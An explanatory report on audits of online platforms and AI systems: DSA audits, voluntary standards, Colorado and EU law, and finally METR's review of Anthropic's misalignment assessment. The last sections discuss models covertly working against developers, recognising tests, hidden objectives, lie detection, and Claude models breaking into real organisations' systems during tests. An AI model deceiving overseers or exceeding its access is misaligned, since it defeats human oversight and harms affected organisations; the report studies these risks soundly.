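Critics also object that platforms define the standards they have to meet. The regulation requires auditors to base their criteria on the benchmarks a company uses to monitor its own compliance. When Facebook handles complaints, it takes "without undue delay" to mean 72 hours. The Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Facebook blocks users for 24 hours after seven violations in a year. An auditor who doubts such a benchmark but finds that the company meets it can give a conclusion of "positive with comments".

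Holznagel argues that a company's benchmarks should supply measurements but not determine what the law means. Otherwise the auditor checks compliance with the company's reading of the Act rather than the Act itself. FTI used readability tests to judge whether X's terms were clear, which shows that an auditor can choose its own measure. Publishing the benchmarks also has some value, because regulators and users can now dispute whether 72 hours is too long.

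When auditors interpret the same duty differently, their results are hard to compare. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* examined how eight platforms let influencers declare paid content. All eight passed, although their auditors seemed to understand the duty differently and tested compliance with varying rigour. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found similar inconsistencies in audits of recommender systems, where terms such as "plain and intelligible language" lack a fixed meaning. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) identifies significant problems in how the auditors of all 19 first-round platforms verified the companies' transparency data.

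Some of the tests were also very small. To check that Facebook acknowledges reports of illegal content, EY said it inspected "a submission" and found that the sender had been sent a receipt. If that was a single randomly chosen report, the formula for clean results gives (1 − *p*)¹ = 0.05, so the failure rate could still be as high as 95%. One test can be stronger evidence if the same code sends every receipt, but the auditor would have to show that the code handles every kind of report the same way and did not change during the year. KPMG found that late or missing receipts were the main problem auditors reported with these reporting mechanisms in 2025.

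### Judging risks by the paperwork

Systemic risks are the hardest part of the Act to audit. Albert found that first-round auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure. The Act also requires platforms to do a new assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. Auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do one, but did not identify any feature that had launched without a required assessment.

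Suppose a video platform changes its feed to show teenagers fewer videos about self-harm. An auditor who checks the process can confirm that managers identified the risk, approved the change and recorded their reasons, but teenagers might still see as many of these videos as before. To check the effect, the auditor could set up test accounts for invented 15-year-olds and count how many such videos they receive before and after the change.

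The regulation directs auditors to assess whether countermeasures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective" and to compare how the platform dealt with the risk before and after introducing them. Yet in its report on YouTube, EY disclaims any assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". EY says this is because algorithms may not work consistently as intended and can contain human bias. Holznagel considers these problems a reason to test the algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte used similar disclaimers.

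Auditors can fairly reply that the duties are new and that there is no agreement on how much risk is acceptable. KPMG's 2026 analysis calls for more guidance. In the second round, only 30% of the conclusions on reducing systemic risks were positive without comments. Another 43% were positive with comments, 9% were negative, and auditors could not reach a conclusion in 17% of cases.

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, a user's own statement of age is no longer sufficient. In 2026, most platforms compared their practices with the guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, but they give auditors a more specific criterion that does not come from the company. They cannot explain FTI's verdict on Pornhub, because FTI had already failed the company in the previous round of audits.

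The Commission also never meant regulators to rely on the audits alone. The regulation describes them as one of several sources of information. That is a fair reason for auditors to leave some questions open, but not for them to say nothing about the duties regulators most want to know about.

An auditor that tests more strictly may also lose its client. The regulation doesn't stop a company from choosing a more lenient firm the following year, and other auditors could conclude from X's change of auditor that strict testing loses clients, whatever X's reason for the change.

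### Researchers' access to data

Article 40 of the Act lets researchers whom the platform has not hired examine some of the same risks. Eligible researchers can get data that is already public on a platform, such as posts. "Vetted" researchers, who must belong to a research organisation and meet other conditions, can also apply through a national regulator for data that is not public. Their research must concern systemic risks or how well platforms reduce them. A platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data or sees a security risk.

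Researchers choose their own questions, so they can study a harm that a company left out of its risk assessment. They can also measure effects that most auditors have not tested, such as what a feed shows to different groups of users. Auditors may use vetted researchers' published findings as evidence. But researchers cannot order a platform to change, and they depend on it for complete and accurate data.

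The detailed rules on data access for vetted researchers took effect on 29 October 2025, too late for the second round of audits. Some auditors marked the relevant duties as not applicable, and others judged companies' preparations without seeing a real request. KPMG counted no negative conclusions on Article 40 in that round, even though the Commission fined X at about the same time, partly for obstructing researchers. For access to public data, auditors reached no conclusion on 24% of platforms.

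Getting access does not guarantee useful data, as Tech Policy Press' article on X's plan points out. The article follows the same team's audit of the tools that Meta and TikTok provide, which are the most mature of their kind. It concludes that whether X's compliance means much will depend on the quality of the data.

Outsiders also need the documents that auditors see. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) analyzes platforms' assessments from 2023 to 2025 and concludes that, in their current form, the assessments are unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability. Companies can black out sensitive parts before publishing them. The Commission refused a request for X's risk assessment, citing a general presumption against disclosure. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found this to be maladministration and recommended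 that the Commission examine the document itself and release as much as possible. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission* reports that the Commission had still not examined the document when the Ombudsman closed the case with the same finding.

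## Voluntary standards as proof of legal compliance

Auditors under the DSA often had to judge a platform against the platform's own interpretation of the law, because there was no agreed interpretation. A published standard could give every auditor the same criteria. Some legislators have also offered companies legal credit for following a private standard or a voluntary framework. That makes sense only if meeting the standard is good evidence that a company has met its legal duty, but the best-known AI standards mostly concern how a company is organised.

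### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

The standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. The organisation decides which of its activities the system covers. It then assesses the risks and the effects on people, compares its safeguards with a list of 38 controls, and justifies any it leaves out. It must also audit itself and correct what goes wrong. To get a certificate, it hires a certification body, which normally carries out a full audit every three years and smaller checks in between.

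The certificate shows that the management system meets the standard, not that any product is safe, and the standard sets no maximum error rate. Suppose the vendor of the benefits chatbot sets its own limit of 5% wrong answers to eligibility questions. Its staff measure the rate every month, find it is 4%, and report this to managers. The vendor could earn the certificate even though the city's contract allows an error rate of only 0.1%. If each of the year's 200,000 conversations included one eligibility question, 8,000 would contain a wrong answer.

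The certificate would still be useful to the council, because a vendor that measures errors every month is more likely to notice when a change in the benefit rules has made the answers out of date. But the council would need to check the certificate's scope, because it might cover a different product.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies. It builds on a general standard for certifying management systems, which bars certifiers from advising clients on the systems they certify. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements on auditors' knowledge of AI and on how long an audit should take. These rules make it harder to sell a certificate after a cursory visit. But the client still chooses and pays the certifier, and even a well-qualified auditor examines only the management system.

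### The NIST framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance with no certificate. Under its four functions, an organisation assigns responsibility for AI risks ("govern"), works out where a system will be used and whom it could harm ("map"), tests and tracks those risks ("measure"), and decides what to do about them ("manage").

Organisations choose which parts of the framework to apply and how much risk to accept. Two companies could both follow it even if one tolerates an error in every hundred decisions and the other tolerates one in ten thousand. This flexibility suits a guide for organisations as different as hospitals and banks, but it also means there is no agreed test for whether a company "complies", which becomes a problem when a law refers to the framework.

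### Security audits as a precedent

Industry groups often point to computer security, where private audits are already routine. In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm uses criteria from the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, to examine how a service company protects its customers' data. A Type 1 report covers the design of the company's safeguards on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year.

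BSA's *Enhancing AI Accountability*, a 2024 article from a software-industry trade group, explains that US law generally does not require these audits. Companies buy them because customers ask for proof that their data is safe, and because some states offer legal protection for following recognised security standards. In Ohio, for example, companies that follow certain security frameworks have a defence against some data-breach lawsuits.

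The SOC 2 precedent shows that audits can become common without a mandate, and a Type 2 report provides evidence that safeguards operated in practice. But the customer who reads a SOC 2 report is usually the party whose data is at risk, and it can switch vendors. A tenant whom a screening tool rejects is not the vendor's customer and would probably never see an audit report on the tool. The landlord, who is the customer, may care more about the tool's price than its errors. Commercial pressure therefore does less to keep AI audits reliable when the people at risk are not the buyers.

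### Colorado's defence and its replacement

Colorado's first AI law, signed in May 2024, required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, such as those on jobs and loans. According to IRMI, a publisher of insurance reference works, a company accused of a violation had a defence if it met two conditions. It had to have found and fixed the violation through feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. Apart from the violation, it also had to comply with the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, another recognised framework at least about as strict as the law, or one that the attorney general had designated.

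A certificate alone would therefore not have protected a company. The company had to find and fix the violation, so protection depended on a result and gave companies a reason to look for their own faults. The second condition was harder to apply because a court would have had to decide what it means to comply with guidance that leaves most choices to the user.

No case appears to have tested the defence. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, and after a federal lawsuit challenged it, Attorney General Phil Weiser said he would not enforce it that summer (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

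The new law removes the defence, according to a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a think tank. It also removes a presumption that companies obeying the old law's specific duties had taken reasonable care. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives no credit for following a voluntary framework and does not require audits. Developers must instead tell deployers about a tool's known limitations. Deployers must tell people when they use such a tool in an important decision, explain an unfavourable outcome within 30 days, and offer a human review on request where commercially reasonable.

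Companies still get some credit for obeying other laws. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. A lender doesn't have to send a second notice if the one required by federal law already contains the necessary information. Public authorities wrote and enforce those rules, so a company cannot get the credit by choosing a lenient private standard.

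The new Colorado law also provides that complying with it is no defence under any other law. A company sued for discrimination could still try to use a certificate as evidence that it had been careful. The Colorado law does not specify how much weight a court should give the certificate, whereas California has its own rule on audits as evidence.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, companies will usually have 60 days after receiving a notice to fix a violation, so they can wait for the state to find faults, whereas the old defence would have rewarded them for finding faults themselves. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the work in the first year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

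### The EU's presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act gives standards a stronger legal role than Colorado did. The European Commission asks two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write "harmonised standards" for the Act, then publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal. A high-risk AI system that meets such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, though an authority can still find that the system breaks the law.

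So far the presumption covers little. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing on the law's timetable, counted one harmonised standard by October 2026. That standard, EN 18286, specifies a quality management system for organisations that provide AI systems (CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It gained legal effect on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). It concerns a company's procedures, and companies still have no harmonised standard for the Act's requirements on accuracy, training data or human oversight.

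An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a company the presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office judged ISO/IEC 42001 not fully aligned with the Act in May 2024, so it is not among the EU's harmonised standards. A certified company may be able to reuse some of its paperwork, but it still has to show that it meets the Act's requirements.

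### Self-assessment and its exceptions

A developer, which the Act calls a provider, must complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system or putting it into use. This procedure is meant to show that the system meets the legal requirements. Under Article 43, providers can carry out the assessment themselves for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring, education and decisions on public benefits.

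The provider first checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines the system's technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the rules on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. Finally, it checks that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and, in most cases, registers the system in an EU database. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

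If a European city let the benefits chatbot decide who qualifies, the vendor could declare it compliant without any outsider testing it. This would be a first-party audit with legal effect. A false declaration is risky for the vendor, because authorities can demand the documentation, order the system off the market and impose fines. But they would have to examine the system first, and the procedure doesn't require them to.

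Two groups of systems can need assessment by an outside body. The first is AI in products that already require outside inspection, such as many medical devices, where the inspectors also check the AI requirements. The second is biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body, an inspection organisation that a national government has approved. For systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisor does the assessment instead.

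For biometric systems, a private standard can thus replace an outside examination. Little may be lost if the standards are demanding and specific, but if they are vague, providers of some of the most sensitive systems will be able to approve their own products without having to meet clear criteria.

None of these assessments is compulsory yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the deadlines and entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026)). The rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The deadlines were moved partly because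 the standards were not ready, so the private committees' slow work helped postpone legal protection for the public.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026 (Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026)). By October, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these models. It points companies to a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which it describes as a practical tool comparable to such standards. Unlike following a harmonised standard, following the code does not create a presumption of conformity, according to the European Parliament briefing.

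For the most capable models, the code asks companies to have qualified independent evaluators test for systemic risks, in addition to the companies' own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least about as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the company must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. It must also justify the lack of an outside evaluation to the AI Office.

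This goes further than the self-assessment of hiring tools, because an outsider normally tests the model itself. The second exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it could let providers avoid outside testing by searching half-heartedly. The code suggests a public call open for 20 business days, which the AI Office can at least check.

The legal routes differ in what a company has to follow and what it gets in return.

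| Route | What the company follows | Legal credit | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 law | NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or an accepted alternative | A defence, if it also found and fixed the violation | Replacement signed before any known enforcement |
| Colorado's new law | The duties in the law | None for voluntary frameworks | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU, high-risk systems | Harmonised standards | Presumption of conformity with the requirements covered | One standard available; duties start December 2027 |
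| EU, general-purpose models | Code of practice | A way to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption | Commission can enforce the underlying duties |

### How an audit can meet a standard and miss its purpose

A legal presumption of compliance is only as good as the standard it relies on. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota et al., 2026) studies a standard for probabilistic genotyping software, which helps decide criminal cases. The software compares a suspect's DNA with a crime scene sample, which often contains several people's DNA, and produces a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means that the DNA findings are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed to the sample as if an unknown person did.

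A US forensic laboratory has to test the software in a validation study, which the researchers treat as an audit, before using it in cases. Since 2020, ASB 018, a standard from the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, has set requirements for these studies. One purpose of a study is to establish which kinds of sample the software can handle, for example mixtures from up to four people. In two federal cases, judges excluded results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had validated.

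Jin and colleagues found five public reports on STRmix, a leading program, from laboratories in New York City, Colorado, Florida and Maryland. They listed everything a laboratory "shall" do under the standard and looked in each report for passages that could satisfy each requirement, reading ambiguous wording as permissively as possible. All five reports could count as compliant, even though they fell short of the standard's goals when the researchers compared them.

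| Goal of the standard | What the standard requires | What the reports contain |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the analyst as well as the software | Evaluate users' inputs, with no duty to measure their effect on error rates | Two reports measured error rates using the true number of contributors, not an analyst's estimate |
| Judge results against limits set in advance | "Address" accuracy and related measures | Results described as "high" or "as expected", with no explicit limit |
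| Test enough samples | Perform "sufficient" studies | In one report, a single four-person sample to test whether repeated runs agree |
| Set boundaries on use | No duty to state the limitations found | No type of sample ruled out because of observed failures |
| Let outsiders check the work | Document the study and keep the records | Test mixtures often described only as "varying" |

The first gap matters because an analyst has to tell the software how many people contributed to a sample, and this is hard to judge. In one New York study, analysts gave too low a number for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and some of these mistakes led the software to miss true contributors. An audit that supplies the correct number would probably understate the errors in real cases, because analysts got the number right for at most 15 of those 40 mixtures.

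Laboratories also explained failures away. One New York report described false positives, which wrongly link a person to a sample, as "not a failure of STRmix". Another stated that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain wrong results, but the laboratory had not tested whether analysts do. Maryland's report found false-positive rates of up to 1.3% and described the software as performing "as expected". Without a limit set in advance, no result could count as a fail, even though a defence lawyer might reasonably consider that rate too high.

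A claim of compliance can still influence a court. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the judge treated the software's compliance with standards, including those of the academy's board, as a reason to admit the evidence. A defendant would then have to persuade the court to look past the standard and examine how the laboratory tested the software.

The study shows what ASB 018 permits, which may differ from what inspectors would accept. Only Maryland's report claims compliance, and three of the five reports predate the standard. Those three could comply anyway, which suggests that the standard requires little beyond what laboratories already did. The sample is also small, since the developer reports that 91 US laboratories use the software. Two of the five researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such evidence, so they have relevant experience and possibly a stake in the debate.

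### Arguments for and against reuse

The most practical argument for letting companies reuse voluntary audits is that it saves money. A company that sells one product in twenty jurisdictions would prefer one audit to twenty, and small firms can least afford repeated audits. Common standards can also make results easier to compare than those of the DSA audits, and standards committees include engineers with knowledge that few legislators have.

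BSA argues that governments should not require third-party AI audits until international standards exist, and that the field also lacks qualified auditors and a body to supervise them. This is a serious objection to a hasty mandate, but it also weakens the case for giving companies legal credit for following voluntary standards, because standards too immature to support a compulsory audit are also too immature to excuse a company from scrutiny. Since BSA wrote in 2024, ISO/IEC 42006 and EN 18286 have filled part of the gap. Both concern organisations and procedures, so auditors still lack agreed tests for many of AI systems' effects on people.

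Critics also object to who writes the standards. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, an article summarising research by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that 55% of the 143 members of the European committee on AI standards represented companies or consultancies, while only 9% represented civil society. The committee decides, for example, whether a requirement should contain a number or the word "appropriate". The membership figures do not show that companies weakened any standard, and a committee without company members would lack expertise.

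Outsiders have trouble finding out how such decisions are made. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the standards bodies published neither minutes nor lists of participants. The European Commission answered in *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle of standard-setting and part of the bodies' mandatory code of conduct. The group then complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry (*How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). In April 2026 she wanted to know whether the Commission has legal means to require more openness. On 27 November she asked it to improve transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

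Open procedures alone would not be enough. The board behind ASB 018 works under national rules that require openness, balance and consensus, yet its standard is full of words such as "address" and "consider". Vague wording can be the easiest way to reach consensus, since each member can read it as permitting what their organisation already does. Jin and colleagues recommend bringing in people who will challenge the audits, such as defence lawyers, because the laboratories that use the standard have reason to prefer flexibility.

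### What a regulator would need

Before a regulator relies on a voluntary audit, someone has to turn the legal duty into criteria that a system can fail. In 2024, Lam and colleagues proposed "criterion audits" for this purpose, drawing on their experience auditing hiring tools in New York. Each criterion would have to be specific enough for an outside auditor to reach a clear opinion on whether the organisation meets it. For the benefits chatbot, a criterion could be "at most one wrong answer per thousand eligibility questions, in each language the city offers", if the standard also specified how to choose the questions and how many to ask. "The vendor considers accuracy" would be too vague for an auditor to judge.

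Fixed criteria can go out of date as AI changes. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim et al., 2024) argues that publishing standards one by one could do harm by producing many inconsistent rules, and proposes a permanent board to develop and update audit methods. BSA points out that a similar body in US finance sets rules for the auditors of public companies, inspects their work and disciplines them. An AI board with the same powers could act against an auditor who passes every client, which a standards committee cannot do. Its members and funding would need to be independent of the companies and auditors it supervises, or it would have the same problem of industry influence.

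The legal credit should cover only the system, version and use that the auditor examined, and should lapse when any of these changes substantially. The regulator should receive the full report, including failed tests, not only a certificate. It also needs the power to repeat tests, to withdraw the credit when complaints or new evidence contradict the audit, and to penalise false statements.

Few current certificates would meet these conditions for a whole legal duty, but a regulator could accept a certificate for part of a duty. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could count as evidence that the chatbot's vendor keeps incident records and assigns someone to read them. The regulator could then skip those checks and spend the time asking the chatbot eligibility questions.

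## METR's review of Anthropic and the proposed levels of frontier audit

No agreed standard lets an auditor pass or fail an AI model on whether it might secretly work against the people who run it, although a certifier can check whether a company keeps incident records. Researchers call a model misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Some frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, now assess this risk themselves and let outsiders review the result. One reviewer is METR, a California non-profit that studies the capabilities and dangers of AI models. In October 2026 it published a review of an assessment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

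### The claim under review

Anthropic's assessment, published on 14 August 2026, covers the company's models as of 15 July, including an internal model it has no plans to release. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the misalignment known to Anthropic should do little harm. Severe misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed is very unlikely to be present across all of a model's behaviour, and the expected harm from a kind that appears only in certain contexts is low. Safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment, but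 are only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the pervasive kind. Anthropic also claims that it has considered the relevant threats well enough and that there is little risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model.

Anthropic is therefore least sure of its safeguards in the worst case, where its rating depends mainly on that case being unlikely. The company also acknowledges that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes or may increase suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

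### METR's agreement and its doubts

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because they trusted the safeguards or the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

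A reviewer can accept the conclusion while distrusting the evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chance that a model is severely misaligned is 10%, the chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe is 1%, and the chance that the safeguards would then fail is 50%. Multiplying these gives 0.05%. If the company has badly underestimated misalignment and the true figure is 50%, the result is still only 0.25%, because the model is unlikely to be capable of causing a catastrophe. But if a later model has a 50% chance of being capable of it, the result rises to 2.5% with the first estimate of misalignment and 12.5% with the second. Agreement about the models of July 2026 therefore gives little assurance about more capable ones.

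The doubt about detection weakens the evidence in a different way, because dangerous models may also get low ratings. If Anthropic's methods rated 95% of safe models as low-risk, but also 80% of dangerous ones (again, invented figures), a low rating would be only about 1.2 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one.

METR had previously assessed Anthropic's conclusions separately from the evidence for them. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read internal documents, put written questions to the company and interviewed staff, and it agreed that the risk was low. It was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk that AI automates research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion,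 which rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, about one in six of their colleagues could still disagree.

### What the public could learn

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic's feedback led to minor edits but did not change their conclusions. However, Anthropic withheld some examples from the published version of its own report, and those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers cannot judge how serious the examples are without seeing them.

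METR had access to much more information for its next assessment but made a smaller share of it public. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

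METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came from the same work. METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Outsiders would want to check that judgment, especially since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, but for now they mostly have to rely on METR's reading of the evidence.

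The terms of access have also changed. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and desks. According to a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic has no veto over the METR staff's published risk analysis. The November redactions show that a company can withhold a great deal of evidence without vetoing a conclusion.

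### Why audit the whole company

In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a more formal system of audits for frontier developers. Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes such audits. His co-authors include three METR staff and people from other organisations that assess AI companies, so some of them have a professional interest in the proposal.

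The proposal for frontier audits would have auditors examine a company's systems, computing hardware and governance together. An auditor who tests one component in isolation may draw the wrong conclusion about the whole, which the proposal calls an "abstraction error". A model that customers never use can also cause harm, for example if it runs inside the company with access to valuable code.

Anthropic's August report gives an example of what model testing would miss. The company has filters, called classifiers, meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web, it ran 133 million conversations with contractors without these filters over eleven months. An auditor could have thoroughly tested the model and its filters and found that they worked. To discover that the filters were off, the auditor would have needed records of how the company used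 them. METR's misalignment review did not cover this part of the report.

METR tried a company-level approach in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, inside those companies during a single month. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) judged that assessing a company periodically looked more promising than assessing a single model at release. Internal use may begin long before a model's release, so release is a poor time to look for the risks from that use.

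### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. At higher levels, auditors see more, take less on trust, and work for longer, from a time-limited audit of one system at the first level to continuous verification at the fourth.

| Level | What the auditor examines | Confidence in the result | Status in January 2026 |
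|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, relying heavily on information from the company | Limited, and mostly about that system | The best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Company-wide risks, with more non-public information | Higher, with less reliance on the company's statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Higher again | Not yet feasible |
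| AAL-4 | The same range, verified continuously | High enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The level describes the audit, not the company's safety. A company could do well in an AAL-1 audit and badly in an AAL-2 audit because the second auditor had access to records that the first did not.

METR's October review was at most an AAL-1 audit, since the reviewers relied on the company's own report. Its November work, which used extensive non-public data, has some features of AAL-2, but it covered one kind of risk at one company, and AAL-2 calls for a broader assessment. No auditor can yet rule out that a frontier developer is deceiving it in some important way.

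### What different kinds of access reveal

Casper, Ezell and colleagues called for deeper access before these levels were proposed. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), they argued that black-box auditors miss too much because they find only the failures that their prompts happen to trigger. If the model refuses a dangerous request, the auditor may not be able to tell whether the model lacks the knowledge to answer, has learned to withhold it, or whether a separate filter produced the refusal.

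Auditors with white-box access can read a model's weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). They can also calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output. They can use gradients to search systematically for inputs that make the model misbehave. Auditors who are allowed to train the model further can also check whether a little extra training brings out a dangerous skill that it normally refuses to use.

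Casper and colleagues also wanted access "outside the box", to training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results. Training data can show what the company rewarded and whether a model has already seen a test's questions, which would make a good score meaningless. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an experiment in which teams tried to find an objective that researchers had hidden in a language model. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, but a team with only black-box access did not. The comparison does not show whether the weights or the data made the difference.

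Company records can reveal events that no test of the finished model would reproduce. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company found a fourth in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. METR's request for records had led Anthropic to look at transcripts its first search had missed. An auditor who accepted the original collection as complete would have missed the fourth incident too. Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

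Employees can explain what the records leave out. During the 2025 review, METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunication that a black-box test could not have uncovered. The miscommunication was about training methods, some of which might have made the model's written reasoning harder to monitor reliably.

### Measuring the value of access

More access can help an auditor, but so can more test data or more computing power. Goyal and colleagues measured the effects of all three in November 2026. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks. For each task they varied how much of the target model a probe could see, how many of the model's responses it could learn from, and how large the probe was. They ran each combination 64 times.

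Two tasks involved small models that sort cases into two classes. In one, the probe had to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between the model's average predictions for two groups. In the other, it had to detect when a dishonest developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The third task was to distinguish four language models' lies from their honest replies. These models had 24 to 72 billion parameters.

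For the two detection tasks, the score (AUROC) is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Task | What helped most | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | Data and computing power | With larger probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10; more access cut it by 0.01 to 0.03 |
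| Detecting substituted answers | Access | With predictions alone the score stayed near 0.5; it rose with access to the raw score and internal layers |
| Detecting lies | Access to one internal layer | The layer nearest the output added 0.13; each further layer added 0.01 or less |

The fairness result follows from basic statistics. A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of a model's outputs. A black-box auditor can already observe those outputs and mainly needs more of them. Suppose an auditor tests 50 people from each group and the model approves about half of them. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimated gap, is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50), or 10 percentage points. With 5,000 people from each group, it falls to one point. An auditor checking whether the benefits chatbot gives Somali speakers worse answers would therefore gain more from extra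 test questions than from the underlying model's weights.

When answers were substituted, extra data could not make up for missing access. A yes-or-no prediction doesn't show which input produced it, so the probe could do no better than chance. Internal layers keep more information about the input and would be harder for a developer to fake.

In lie detection, data and access could partly replace each other. Probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. They reached 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and access to that layer.

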